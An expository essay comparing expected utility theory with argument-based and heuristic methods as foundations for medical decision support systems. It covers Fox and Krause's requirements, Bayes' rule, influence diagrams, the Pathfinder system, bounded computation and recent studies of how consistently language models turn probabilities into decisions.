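# Alternatives to expected utility theory as a basis for decision support systems

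## Decision support systems and the expected utility rule

A decision support system is a computer program that helps a person make a decision. Some recommend an option, such as one of two treatments. Others organise the information relevant to the choice, and many do both. Doctors and programmers have tried them in medicine since the 1960s. Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, describe about fifteen years of mainly numerical programs, including de Dombal's work on diagnosing abdominal pain, followed by a turn in the 1970s towards programs that reasoned from stored rules.

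A decision support system needs a method for turning the facts of a case into a recommendation. In the standard method, which comes from decision theory, the program assigns a number to how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each option, and recommends the option with the highest total. This is the expected utility rule, and Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, calls it the dominating approach wherever the probabilities are known. From the 1980s, John Fox, a researcher at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and his colleagues argued that the program should instead set out reasons for and against each option in a form that a clinician can read and dispute. Other critics of the rule prefer short lists of yes-or-no questions, or a fixed limit on the risk of disaster. The choice of method matters most in hazardous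 domains, where a wrong decision can kill, injure or cause a major accident.

### Advising, acting and expert systems

Fox and Krause ask that a system "make or recommend" good decisions. The two differ in how much chance a person has to stop a mistake, even if the calculation is identical. A program that recommends passes its output to a person, such as a doctor who reads that the patient should go to coronary care, agrees or disagrees, and writes the order. A program that acts carries out the choice itself, as when software books the bed or changes the rate of a drug infusion. Some programs fall in between, such as one that goes ahead unless a supervisor objects within a minute. Whether the supervisor can catch a mistake then depends largely on whether a minute is long enough to look at the patient. When nobody has time to check a program's advice, the result in practice is much the same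 as if the program had acted itself.

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a program that reasons from stored specialist knowledge. Fox and Krause quote a 1988 definition by Buchanan and Smith, in which the program reasons with symbolic as well as mathematical knowledge, uses plausible rules of thumb alongside procedures that are certain to work, and performs as well as specialists. It also makes its knowledge and the reasons for its answers understandable, and it stays flexible. A typical stored rule, from one of Fox's own early programs, contains no numbers and is roughly that if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then cancer is possible. The definition was partly an aspiration, since Buchanan and Smith admitted that developers achieved understandability and flexibility less often than the other three properties.

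The term "decision support system" describes what a program is used for, while "expert system" describes how it works. A program that multiplies probabilities from a table of past patients can support a decision without being an expert system in Buchanan and Smith's sense. An expert system that closes a valve automatically does not support a person's decision.

### The rule and a worked case

The statistician Dennis Lindley put the standard method into three steps in his book *Making Decisions*, in a passage that Fox and Krause quote. First, express every uncertainty in the situation as a probability. Second, express the value of every consequence as a utility, a number for how good the outcome is to the decision maker. Third, take the decision with the greatest expected utility. If an option has n possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, then

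expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

An invented case shows the rule at work. A patient arrives at a hospital with chest pain. The cause may be an infarct (a heart attack, in which part of the heart muscle dies for want of blood) or something harmless. The doctor can send the patient to coronary care, with constant monitoring, or to an ordinary ward. Suppose that the four possible outcomes have these utilities:

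| | Infarct | No infarct |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | 80 | 95 |
| Ordinary ward | 30 | 100 |

The worst outcome by far is an infarct on a ward where nobody is watching for it. Coronary care for a patient who does not need it costs only a little, in discomfort and needless tests. If the probability of an infarct is 15%, the two options score as follows:

Coronary care: 0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 95 = 92.75

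Ordinary ward: 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 100 = 89.5

The program recommends coronary care, although the patient most likely has no infarct. It would recommend the ward if the probability of an infarct, p, were low enough. Coronary care scores 80p + 95(1 − p) = 95 − 15p, and the ward scores 30p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 70p. The two scores are equal when 55p = 5, so p = 5/55, or about 9%. The patient should go to coronary care if p is above 9% and to the ward if it is below.

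The numerator, 5, is what a patient without an infarct loses by going to coronary care (100 − 95). The denominator, 55, is that loss plus the 50 points that a patient with an infarct gains there (80 − 30). The threshold is low because missing an infarct is ten times as bad as a needless admission. The doctor needs a precise probability only near the 9% threshold, since probabilities of 15% and 25% both lead to coronary care.

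The utilities must be chosen with care, because the result depends on the distances between them as well as their order. If we raise the utility of an infarct on the ward from 30 to 70, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the threshold rises to 5/15, about 33%, and our patient goes to the ward. The zero point and the size of the unit, however, are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each never changes which option has the highest expected utility. A score of 92.75 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the 89.5.

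The 15% could be a frequency (the share of similar patients in the hospital's records who turned out to have an infarct) or the doctor's own degree of belief, and the formula does not specify which. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, holds that probabilities are personal and that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of the probability calculus.

### Bayes' rule

One of those rules governs what happens when new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a piece of evidence E:

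P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not H is true. For a medical test, the inputs are the prevalence of the disease, the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative).

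Suppose that a blood test for infarct has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients like ours, 150 have an infarct, and 120 of them test positive. Of the 850 without one, 85 also test positive. So 120 of the 205 patients with a positive result have an infarct, about 59%, compared with 30 of the 795 with a negative result, just under 4%. A positive result therefore supports coronary care, while a negative result puts the patient below the 9% threshold and sends them to the ward. If a negative result had left the probability at 12%, the patient would have gone to coronary care either way, and the test would not have affected the decision.

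### Influence diagrams

With two options and one disease, an analyst can do the calculations by hand. Real problems have many uncertain quantities and several decisions in sequence, and analysts usually lay them out in an influence diagram. The method dates from the mid-1970s and, as Matheson (2005) recalls, replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, present it as a formal description that computers can process and people of any technical level can easily understand.

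In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter draws the diagram's three main kinds of node as rectangles for decisions, ovals for uncertain quantities and rounded rectangles for what the decision maker values. An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into an uncertain quantity means that its probabilities may depend on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision means that the decision maker will have that information before choosing. An arrow into a value node means that the node it comes from affects how good the result is.

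For the chest-pain case, the diagram needs four nodes: infarct, test result, place of admission and value. Arrows run from infarct to test result, from test result to admission, and from both infarct and admission to value. The diagram can also be used to calculate what the test is worth. Without the arrow from test result to admission, the doctor must choose without knowing the result, and the best available expected utility is 92.75, as before. With the arrow, the doctor can send positives to coronary care and negatives to the ward, for an expected utility of about 95.1. If the test itself does no harm, it is worth about 2.3 points. An arrow from infarct to admission would represent a doctor who knew whether the patient had an infarct. That doctor's expected utility would be 97, so no test can be worth more than 4.25 points in this case.

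In Shachter's own, harder medical example, a patient may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that she is unlikely to survive without treatment. The standard drug has serious side effects. A biopsy would help to settle the diagnosis, but it removes brain tissue and carries other dangers. The diagram includes two decisions, whether to do the biopsy and whether to give the drug, and shows that getting information from the biopsy puts the patient's quality of life at risk.

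The strongest assumptions in such a diagram are its missing arrows, since each one means that one thing has no direct bearing on another. Shachter illustrates the danger with a 1956 model of contract bidding. Its mathematics contained the assumption that, once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids carry no further information about what the contract is worth. This was false, but analysts discovered the error only in 1971, by studying bids, after oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast. In hindsight, a diagram would have made the assumption visible as a missing arrow between two nodes, although someone would still have had to notice that the arrow was missing.

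### Bounded rationality

The expected utility rule requires a list of options, a list of outcomes and a full set of probabilities and utilities. Hansson distinguishes four states of knowledge: certainty, risk (all the probabilities are known), uncertainty (partial knowledge of them) and ignorance (none). The rule in its plain form applies to decisions under risk, and Hansson thinks that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between risk and ignorance. Herbert Simon, who studied decisions in organisations, divided decision-making into noticing that a decision is needed, finding possible courses of action, and choosing among them. Hansson points out that decision theory has dealt almost only with choosing. Yet developing the options was the dominant phase in 21 of 25 real decision processes that Mintzberg and colleagues examined in the 1970s.

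Simon made a more basic complaint in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The classical theory, he wrote, requires a person to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently and know the probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do, or even can, perform these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed to study a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people really have. This later became known as bounded rationality, which Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines as rational choice that takes account of the decision maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity.

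Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means setting a level that is good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 and accept the first offer of at least that much. Satisficing also greatly reduces the search in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in the two positions he tried.

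According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon at first kept expected utility as the standard for rational choice and objected to the effort of following it, so his early criticism was not a refutation of the principle. The same entry separates a normative theory, which supplies the standard for judging a decision, from a prescriptive one, which recommends how to make it. Someone can hold that the best decision is the one with the highest expected utility and still deny that a doctor, or a program, should try to calculate it. A computer removes much of the limit on calculation, but the limit on knowledge remains unless somebody has collected the figures.

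### Four requirements for an acceptable system

If the expected utility rule is one candidate among several, all of them need to be judged by the same standards. Fox and Krause proposed four such standards in 1992. They reported that people had by then begun to fear catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish, and that some had called for restrictions on decision support systems in safety-critical work.

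Robustness comes first on their list. The system must make or recommend good decisions, and its performance must decline gracefully when conditions are poor. They thought that statistical programs were fairly robust, provided that the numbers Lindley asks for were available. They considered expert systems brittle, because performance could collapse suddenly, perhaps without any sign to the user, in a situation for which nobody had written a rule.

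Fox and Krause call a system flexible if it can cope with the way decisions arise in practice. A clinician seldom faces one isolated diagnosis, and must also work out which tests to order, which treatments are feasible and whether a decision is necessary at all. The chest-pain model above falls far short of this. It includes only one disease and a choice between two beds, so it would assign even a patient with a torn aorta to one of them.

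Accountability requires that when a decision leads to an error, people can establish the reasons for it clearly enough to assign credit or blame, whether through explanations, an audit trail or some other means. Fox and Krause also include under accountability the requirement that a skilled human supervisor be able to intervene effectively. A system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a perfect log may explain a death the next morning but would not have helped the nurse who had ten seconds to act. The ability to change a decision in time should therefore have its own name, controllability.

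The fourth requirement is soundness, meaning that the critical parts of the system must rest on a well-developed and justified theory. Fox and Krause argue that designers need grounds for confidence beforehand because trials that prove a system's benefit are very hard to carry out in a field like medicine. Without a theory, designers cannot predict how a program will behave under adverse conditions. Expected utility has its clearest advantage here, since decision theorists can derive the rule from a few conditions on consistent preference, whereas expert systems, by Fox and Krause's own account, had no general theory of decision making.

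Fox and Krause, who advocate an alternative to expected utility, leave accuracy off their list, though one might expect it there. They say that "good" decisions need a criterion but do not specify one. They acknowledge that many specialists follow Lindley in regarding expected utility as the only correct approach, and those specialists would use expected utility itself as the criterion. Any other method would then count as good only to the extent that its recommendations matched those of the expected utility rule. A fairer comparison uses facts that both camps accept, such as how often the advice was right and what happened to the patients.

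## The case for building decision support on expected utility

In the early 1980s, few builders of expert systems shared Lindley's confidence in probability and expected utility. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalls being told when he arrived at Stanford that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. Many researchers there preferred certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 that represent how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a hypothesis. The objections to probability were mainly practical. Twenty yes-or-no findings for a patient can occur in about a million combinations, and no expert can supply a probability for each. To avoid this, builders usually assumed that findings are independent of one another once the disease is known, which is often false.

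A small group set out to defend probability. According to Heckerman, Judea Pearl and Peter Cheeseman started the debate at a conference in 1984, and Cheeseman published "In Defense of Probability" the next year. Max Henrion developed a way to estimate probabilities in large networks by random sampling. Eric Horvitz, Jack Breese and Heckerman, all then at Stanford, wanted to build expert systems on expected utility theory, storing the expert's knowledge as probabilities and the decision maker's preferences as utilities.

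The main reason proponents gave for building decision support on expected utility was that experts make mistakes. Heckerman (1991) argues in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that experts, like everyone else, often go wrong when deciding under uncertainty. A program that imitates their recommendations tends to reproduce their errors. He proposes "normative" expert systems, which take their knowledge from the expert and their method of reasoning from decision theory.

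### From consistent preferences to expected utility

The argument for representing beliefs as probabilities goes back to Richard Cox, who published it in 1946. In Heckerman's version, we assume that a single number can express a person's belief in any statement. We also assume that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in B and belief in A given B, and that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A. Given these assumptions and some mild technical conditions, the numbers must follow the rules of probability. The assumption of a single number is the easiest to dispute. A doctor who has seen thousands of similar patients and a doctor who has seen none might both put the risk of an infarct at 15%, and the number does not record the difference in their experience. Heckerman replies that people can use upper and lower bounds instead, and that most decisions are not sensitive to small changes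 in the probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added the argument for utilities in the 1940s. Heckerman presents a version by his supervisor, Ronald Howard, which has five conditions:

- Orderability: given any two outcomes, the decision maker prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if an outcome lies between the best and the worst, there is some gamble between the best and the worst that the decision maker finds exactly as good as having the middle outcome for certain.
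- Substitutability: if the decision maker is indifferent between two things, either can replace the other in any decision.
- Decomposability: a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles is as good as a single gamble with the same overall chances. Howard calls this "no fun in gambling".
- Monotonicity: of two gambles with the same two prizes, the decision maker prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize.

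The chest-pain case shows how these conditions lead to the rule. The best outcome was having no infarct on the ordinary ward, and the worst was having an infarct there. By continuity, some gamble between those two outcomes is as good to the patient as having an infarct in coronary care. Suppose that gamble gives a 71% chance of the best outcome, and that the equivalent gamble for a needless stay in coronary care gives a 93% chance.

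Substitutability allows us to replace the outcomes with these gambles. Coronary care then gives a 15% chance of the 71% gamble and an 85% chance of the 93% gamble. Decomposability makes this equivalent to a single gamble with about a 90% chance of the best outcome. The ward gives an 85% chance of the best outcome, since 85% of such patients have no infarct. The patient should therefore prefer coronary care, by monotonicity. The 71% and 93% are the utilities of 80 and 95 from the original table, rescaled so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1.

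Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works in general. People who decide in line with the axioms behave as if they gave each outcome a utility and maximised expected utility (Horvitz, 1987, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*). A doctor could satisfy the axioms by instinct, without calculating anything. The theorem does not supply the utilities, so a program has to get the 71% from somebody. If that person is not the patient, the advice may serve the wrong person's preferences.

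Heckerman accepts that people often violate these conditions, but he regards them as a standard for how people should decide, so experiments alone cannot refute them. According to Hansson, such a standard fails weakly if someone can depart from it in some decision without being irrational, and strictly if there is some decision in which anyone who follows it is irrational. A designer needs only a weak failure to justify using another rule, but excluding expected utility from decision support altogether on grounds of rationality requires a strict one.

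### A money pump, and what it leaves open

A common defence of orderability is that anyone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money without limit. Suppose a hospital manager owns heart monitor A but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $100 for each swap to a monitor she prefers. A dealer sells her B for A and $100, then C for B and $100, then A for C and $100. She now has the monitor she started with and is $300 poorer, and after ten rounds she will have lost $3,000.

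A similar argument applies to beliefs. *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Holtzman and Breese, 1985) cites a 1982 result by Lindley on non-probabilistic measures of uncertainty, including fuzzy sets. Holtzman and Breese report that, under very weak assumptions, a program that uses such a measure will in some legitimate situations recommend an action that is certain to leave the decision maker worse off.

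These arguments are weaker when applied to a program that only advises. The program has no money to lose, and its user can turn down a bad trade. A money pump does harm only if someone acts on each recommendation and loses something each time. This could happen in a hospital if a program rated coronary care above the ward, an intermediate unit above coronary care, and the ward above the intermediate unit. Staff could move a patient through the whole cycle, with some risk at every transfer, but a doctor would probably notice by the third move. If the staff follow the program automatically, however, they and the program make the decisions together, and the arguments apply to them in full.

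A program can also easily avoid the money pump without giving good advice. One that always recommended the treatment whose name comes first in the alphabet would never have cyclic preferences. It would fail other tests of rationality, but even a program that passed all of them could be badly wrong. If its designers had put the risk of an infarct at 1% for every patient with chest pain, it could be perfectly consistent and still send nearly all of them to the ward.

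### A rule that the user can approve

Holtzman and Breese make another argument that better suits advisory programs. Any program that recommends an action must contain some statement that leads from a description of the situation to a recommendation. They call this statement an "action axiom". It can be implicit, in which case people may take the program's advice without having agreed to the principle behind it. They consider it essential that the axiom be explicit and that the decision maker be able to approve it, because the value of the advice depends on how far the decision maker trusts the program's way of reasoning.

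The rule "Recommend the option with the highest expected utility" meets this requirement because it fits into one sentence and a patient can accept or reject it before seeing any results. But other rules do too, and "Admit everyone with an abnormal heart tracing" is shorter and easier to understand. The argument shows that a program should have an explicit rule, but Holtzman and Breese need further reasons for choosing expected utility. One is Lindley's result. Another is that by 1985 professional decision analysts had developed and tested techniques for building models and getting the numbers from their clients, and Holtzman and Breese knew of nothing comparable for non-probabilistic methods. That was a reasonable ground for choosing a method at the time, but it depends on the state of the tools, which could change.

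A patient can approve the expected utility rule without approving the numbers used to apply it. Holtzman and Breese criticise most designs for expert decision support because they rely on models built in advance, without regard to the decision maker's preferences. Their example, RACHEL, was an experimental system that helped infertile couples choose a medical treatment. It first asked about the couple's preferences and then, in almost every case, built an influence diagram for that couple. After RACHEL solved the diagram, the couple could change any part of it and have it solved again. A couple who disliked the recommendation could therefore find out which of their answers had produced it.

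### Pathfinder

The objection that large medical problems needed too many probabilities remained until somebody built a system that could handle such a problem. In 1983, Heckerman and his colleagues, including Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, began work on Pathfinder, which helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. A wrong diagnosis can be lethal. A patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, had about a 90% chance of a cure with immediate treatment. If the pathologist mistook the disease for a harmless infection, the chance fell below 20% by the time the patient came back with serious symptoms. Non-specialists disagreed with experts in as many as half of all cases.

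Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and about 100 features visible under the microscope. The early versions assumed that the features were independent given the disease, which Heckerman knew was inaccurate. In some diseases, for example, an abundance of follicles (round clusters of cells) makes it much more likely that the channels between them have been destroyed. In 1986 he and Nathwani tried to draw a network that included such dependencies, but failed because Nathwani was not comfortable judging them across the whole field at once.

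Heckerman noticed that Nathwani preferred to think about two diseases at a time and ask which findings would tell them apart. So he had Nathwani draw a small network for each pair of similar diseases, and worked out how to combine these into one large network. For each feature, Nathwani also grouped the diseases that the feature does not help distinguish and gave one set of probabilities for the group. This reduced the number of probabilities he had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. Building the network took about 40 hours.

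In a session, the pathologist reports what she sees and Pathfinder updates the probability of every disease. She can also ask what to look for next. For each remaining feature, Pathfinder calculates how much knowing it is expected to improve the diagnosis, as we did for the blood test for infarct, and subtracts an amount for the money, time and tedium of observing it. In Heckerman's example, the user reports that follicles fill more than 90% of the tissue, lie back to back and show marked polarity. Pathfinder suggests looking for monocytoid cells. The user finds many, and only one disease is left, the early phase of AIDS.

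To value a feature in this way, Pathfinder needs a utility for each combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist names. With 60 diseases, there are 3,600 combinations. Nathwani reduced these to 1,296 by sorting the diseases into 36 groups, each with the same treatment and outlook. Breaking the remaining combinations down into common components made more than 80% of the direct judgments unnecessary, but the work still took about 60 hours.

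Heckerman measured all the outcomes, from a needless course of antibiotics to death, in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, and each outcome was rated by the chance of immediate, painless death that a person would accept to avoid it. Nathwani valued small risks at $20 per micromort, so if he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics counted as 5 micromorts. The conversion to money works only for small risks, because someone who would accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death for $1,000 would not accept certain death for $10 million.

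The utilities were Nathwani's own. Heckerman asked him to imagine having each disease, and to ignore professional embarrassment and legal liability. Heckerman recognised that patients' preferences would differ. In tests, changing the utilities hardly affected Pathfinder's suggestions about what to look for next, but it somewhat affected the choice of diagnosis. So while more than one disease remained possible, Heckerman had Pathfinder give the probabilities and leave the diagnosis to people. He hoped that doctors and patients would one day use a shared decision model to work out the best treatment together. Pathfinder showed that experts could supply probabilities and utilities for a large medical field, but in practice it maximised expected utility only to decide which question to ask next.

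### When time is short

Pathfinder updated its probabilities in less than a second for most features, but it took almost 20 minutes for some features in one large, interconnected part of the network. A pathologist can usually wait that long, but a doctor whose patient cannot breathe has to act sooner. Faster computers do not fully solve the problem, because exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper showed in 1987. In the worst cases, the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

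In the same year, Horvitz proposed treating the time spent computing as part of the decision. More computing makes a probability more precise, which may lead to a better choice, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. The program should continue only while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the harm from the delay.

In the chest-pain case, sending the patient to coronary care at once has an expected utility of 92.75. Suppose the 15% is a quick estimate, and one more minute of computing would change it to either 5% or 25%, with equal chances. At 25%, the patient would still go to coronary care, so the extra minute would gain nothing. At 5%, the program would choose the ward, which would have an expected utility of 96.5, compared with 94.25 for coronary care, a gain of 2.25 points. The expected gain from the extra minute is half of that, or about 1.1 points. If a minute's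 delay lowers expected utility by 0.5 points on average, the program should keep computing.

Suppose that a second minute would change 5% to either 2% or 8%, and 25% to either 15% or 35%. The first two results are still below the 9% threshold and the other two are still above it, so the second minute could not change the decision and the program should stop after the first. If the patient's blood pressure starts to fall, so that each minute loses 2 points, even the first minute would lose more than it gains, and the program should recommend coronary care immediately. But a program that looks only one minute ahead can stop too early, because two minutes together may change a decision that one minute cannot.

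Horvitz's example is an intensive-care patient with rapidly changing breathing problems. The program can estimate the probability of a dangerous condition by random sampling, which is slower but eventually more accurate, or by a simplified model, which gives a rough answer sooner. Sampling is better when the patient is fairly stable. If the patient begins to run short of oxygen, the simplified model is better, and if blood pressure collapses, a stored default rule that needs almost no computing may be best. Horvitz wrote that such constraints could "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". On his account, a rule of thumb can be the right choice under expected utility, provided somebody has estimated its benefits and drawbacks.

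Deciding how long to compute also takes time, so the program would first have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Horvitz acknowledges this objection in a footnote and answers that designers must limit this higher-level reasoning, based on experience or rules of thumb. Much of the work can also take place in advance. In his example, an expert physician had already specified how fast the value of an answer falls with delay, so the program did not have to work this out at the bedside.

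This reply is good enough for engineering, since a designer can try several limits and keep the one with the best results. But it weakens the claim that the system rests on the axioms, because at some point the program follows a limit that nobody has derived from them. Horvitz conceded something similar about the model itself. The axioms don't specify what to include in a model or how detailed it should be, and he thought that deciding this was a much larger task than the part the theory covers.

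### Language models that estimate and maximise

Nathwani put four months of work into building and testing Pathfinder's model. A language model can produce probabilities and utilities for a new problem in a few minutes, without an expert. In *DeLLMa* (2024), a language model lists the unknown quantities that affect the user's goal, forecasts each of them, produces a utility function from the user's description of the goal, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. However, the utilities are then a language model's estimate of what the user wants.

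*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether language models' choices follow from their own estimates. The models decided whether to take on paid tasks that they might fail, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, including Horvitz, obtained much worse results from six small models, of the kind an organisation might run on its own computers to keep data private. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets in medicine, finance and other fields, and first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. In a fresh session, they gave the model the same facts, told it how bad each kind of mistake would be, and asked for a probability and a decision. In one version, a missed event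 was ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same 9% threshold as our chest-pain case.

When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given, and the larger models did little better. The models also changed their probabilities once the costs appeared, although the evidence was the same. This violates the separation between beliefs and utilities on which expected utility theory depends.

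Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility. When the trained models wrote out the calculation, the three best made the wrong choice in fewer than 2% of cases with costs in a familiar form, but they did less well when the form was unfamiliar. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, presenting one decision as a probability threshold of 33%, as a rule that missed cases count twice as much as false alarms, and as a bet at 2:1 odds. Anyone who maximises expected utility should treat all three alike.

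The training reported by Yamin and colleagues makes a model consistent, but not necessarily accurate. The researchers trained each model on its own probabilities, not on actual outcomes, so a model could pass every test and still be wrong about most patients. They also supplied the costs themselves.

A model given no figures for how bad each error is may still act as if it had some. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), also with Yamin and Horvitz among its authors, sets out a way to infer them from a model's stated probabilities and its choices. For example, if a model puts the risk of an infarct at 15% and still chooses the ward, its choice implies that a missed infarct is less than six times as bad as a needless admission. This implicit judgment is the hidden action axiom that Holtzman and Breese warned about, and a patient who would disagree with it has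 no way of knowing without such an analysis.

The program could instead withhold a decision until somebody supplies the missing costs. When Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text, the untrained models, answering directly, correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the figure was 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five. For most of the models, the best arrangement used one trained model to check whether the costs were complete and a second to make the decision. Heckerman had imposed a similar restriction on Pathfinder by hand, when he stopped it from choosing between diseases using preferences that might not be the patient's.

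## The case for reasoning by arguments for and against

Heckerman treated experts' mistakes as a reason not to copy the way they reason. Fox thought that researchers had concentrated on these mistakes and neglected experts' skills. A good doctor notices when a decision is needed, thinks of the possibilities, looks for reasons for and against each, and can explain those reasons to a colleague. In *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions*, Fox (1990) proposed that programs for hazardous work should do the same by following what he called a symbolic decision procedure.

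Fox and Krause developed the idea in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (1991) and in their 1992 paper. They describe a symbolic decision procedure as an "explicit representation of the knowledge required to define, organise and make a decision". The program builds arguments for and against each option, storing each claim with the facts and rules behind it. It then follows explicit rules for comparing the arguments and judging when they are good enough to act on.

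### Probabilities, values and options

A hospital seldom has all the probabilities that the expected utility rule requires. Fox and Krause point out that medical reference books mostly describe a symptom as "typical" or "common". Collecting real frequencies can take years because researchers must wait for enough patients with rare diseases. Figures from one clinic may also be wrong for another. An expert can supply estimates instead, but psychologists have documented many errors in such estimates, and Fox and Krause consider the mental processes behind them obscure.

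Pathfinder is a partial answer to this objection, since Nathwani supplied its 14,000 probabilities from his own judgment. Fox and Krause cite several studies in which programs without precise numbers did about as well as programs with them. In one, by O'Neil and Glowinski, a simple unweighted rule identified which patients had had a heart attack as well as an exact probability calculation did. A defender of expected utility can use this evidence against Fox and Krause, because if precision matters so little, rough estimates will do, and poor statistics are no reason to give up probabilities. Leaving out the numbers also does not remove errors of judgment, since a doctor who overestimates how often weight loss means cancer will put the same mistake into a rule.

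Rare diseases are a problem for both qualitative and probabilistic methods. In a 1991 computer simulation of diagnosis in gynaecology, Chard found that a method of each kind differed only when the diagnosis was uncommon, which Fox and Krause give as a prior probability of 3% or less. Numerical probabilities therefore seem to matter most for rare diseases, where the data needed to estimate them are hardest to collect.

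Fox and Krause also doubt that a single number can represent how good an outcome is. In their example, a patient might prefer a drug to surgery because the drug is painless and cheap and can be taken at home. Surgery has a higher success rate but may harm the patient's quality of life in the long term. Turning all this into one utility is difficult and ethically controversial.

Multi-attribute utility theory typically scores each option separately on attributes such as cost and pain, then combines the scores using weights. Fox and Parsons, in *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, acknowledge that this theory allows for several dimensions of value. They prefer arguments because people can use them even when nobody can put a number on a value, and because arguments record the reason for each judgment.

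However, somebody still has to decide how much pain matters compared with survival. Counting the arguments doesn't avoid this decision, because it gives them all the same weight. In Fox and Krause's example, the drug would have three arguments in favour (painless, cheap, taken at home) and one against (its lower success rate), while surgery would have one in favour and one against. A program that counted arguments would therefore recommend the drug even if surgery cured nine patients in ten and the drug cured one in ten.

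Arguments are more useful when two conflicting values are absolute. Fox and Parsons mention euthanasia, where a complete prohibition on killing may conflict with the belief that a loved one's pain is intolerable. Their system marks this as a contradiction instead of trading one value off against the other. This avoids assigning an arbitrary number, but it leaves the doctor without a recommendation.

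A third objection is that expected utility applies only once somebody has settled what the choice is. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, says the decision maker must first recognise that a decision is needed, identify what kind it is, plan how to make it and work out the options, and must be ready to revise any of these when new information arrives. A human analyst does most of this for a conventional program before anyone uses it.

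The expected utility rule does not prevent a designer from automating those steps. RACHEL built a new influence diagram for almost every couple, and Fox and Krause thank a referee, in a footnote to their 1991 paper, for telling them about similar work. The rule is incomplete, but that does not make it wrong once the options are known. Fox himself thought that builders of expert systems should learn statistical decision theory. Incompleteness is still the best of the three objections, and Horvitz conceded that building the model is the larger task.

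### The strengths of experts

Fox's account of what good decision makers do came largely from James Shanteau, a psychologist who studied what makes experts competent. According to Fox, Shanteau found that experts know which facts are relevant to a decision, what to attend to in a busy environment and when to make an exception to a general rule. They adapt when the task changes, and they can find new solutions. They know enough about their own knowledge to judge which decisions to make and which to leave alone, and they are good at explaining how they decided. Experts use most of these skills before they compare the options, a stage that expected utility theory does not cover.

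Other studies of experts, including some of Shanteau's own, are less flattering. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes a study by Gaeth and Shanteau in which expert soil judges relied on materials irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make. Researchers have also reported that nurses, pathologists, auditors and court judges use irrelevant information or very little information. In clinical psychology, a review of more than fifty comparisons concluded that training improved accuracy but experience added almost nothing, so graduate students did as well as people who had practised for years. Simple formulas that add up a few weighted facts usually outperform the experts, often by a small margin, because they weight the facts consistently.

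Experts may still have an advantage when something unusual happens. Bolger explains this with the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken-leg cue". Someone's habits may let us predict where they will go this evening, but not if they have just broken a leg. Statistical models based on past cases may miss such facts more often than people do, and studies of loan officers offer some support for this.

Bolger suggests storing the expert's knowledge where experts are strong and using a normative system where they are weak, for example in reasoning with probabilities or combining many facts. Fox's proposal fits the first half of this advice well. It also fits the second to some extent, because a program that counts arguments is the kind of very simple formula that tends to beat experts. The evidence for counting arguments therefore comes mainly from research on what experts do badly.

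Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, later concluded that the favourable and unfavourable views of experts were both correct but incomplete, and that competence depends partly on the task. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people become experts only if the task is predictable and they get immediate, accurate feedback. A life insurance underwriter, one of Bolger's examples, may wait many years to learn whether a decision was right. A designer who wants to copy experts therefore needs to check that the field has competent ones.

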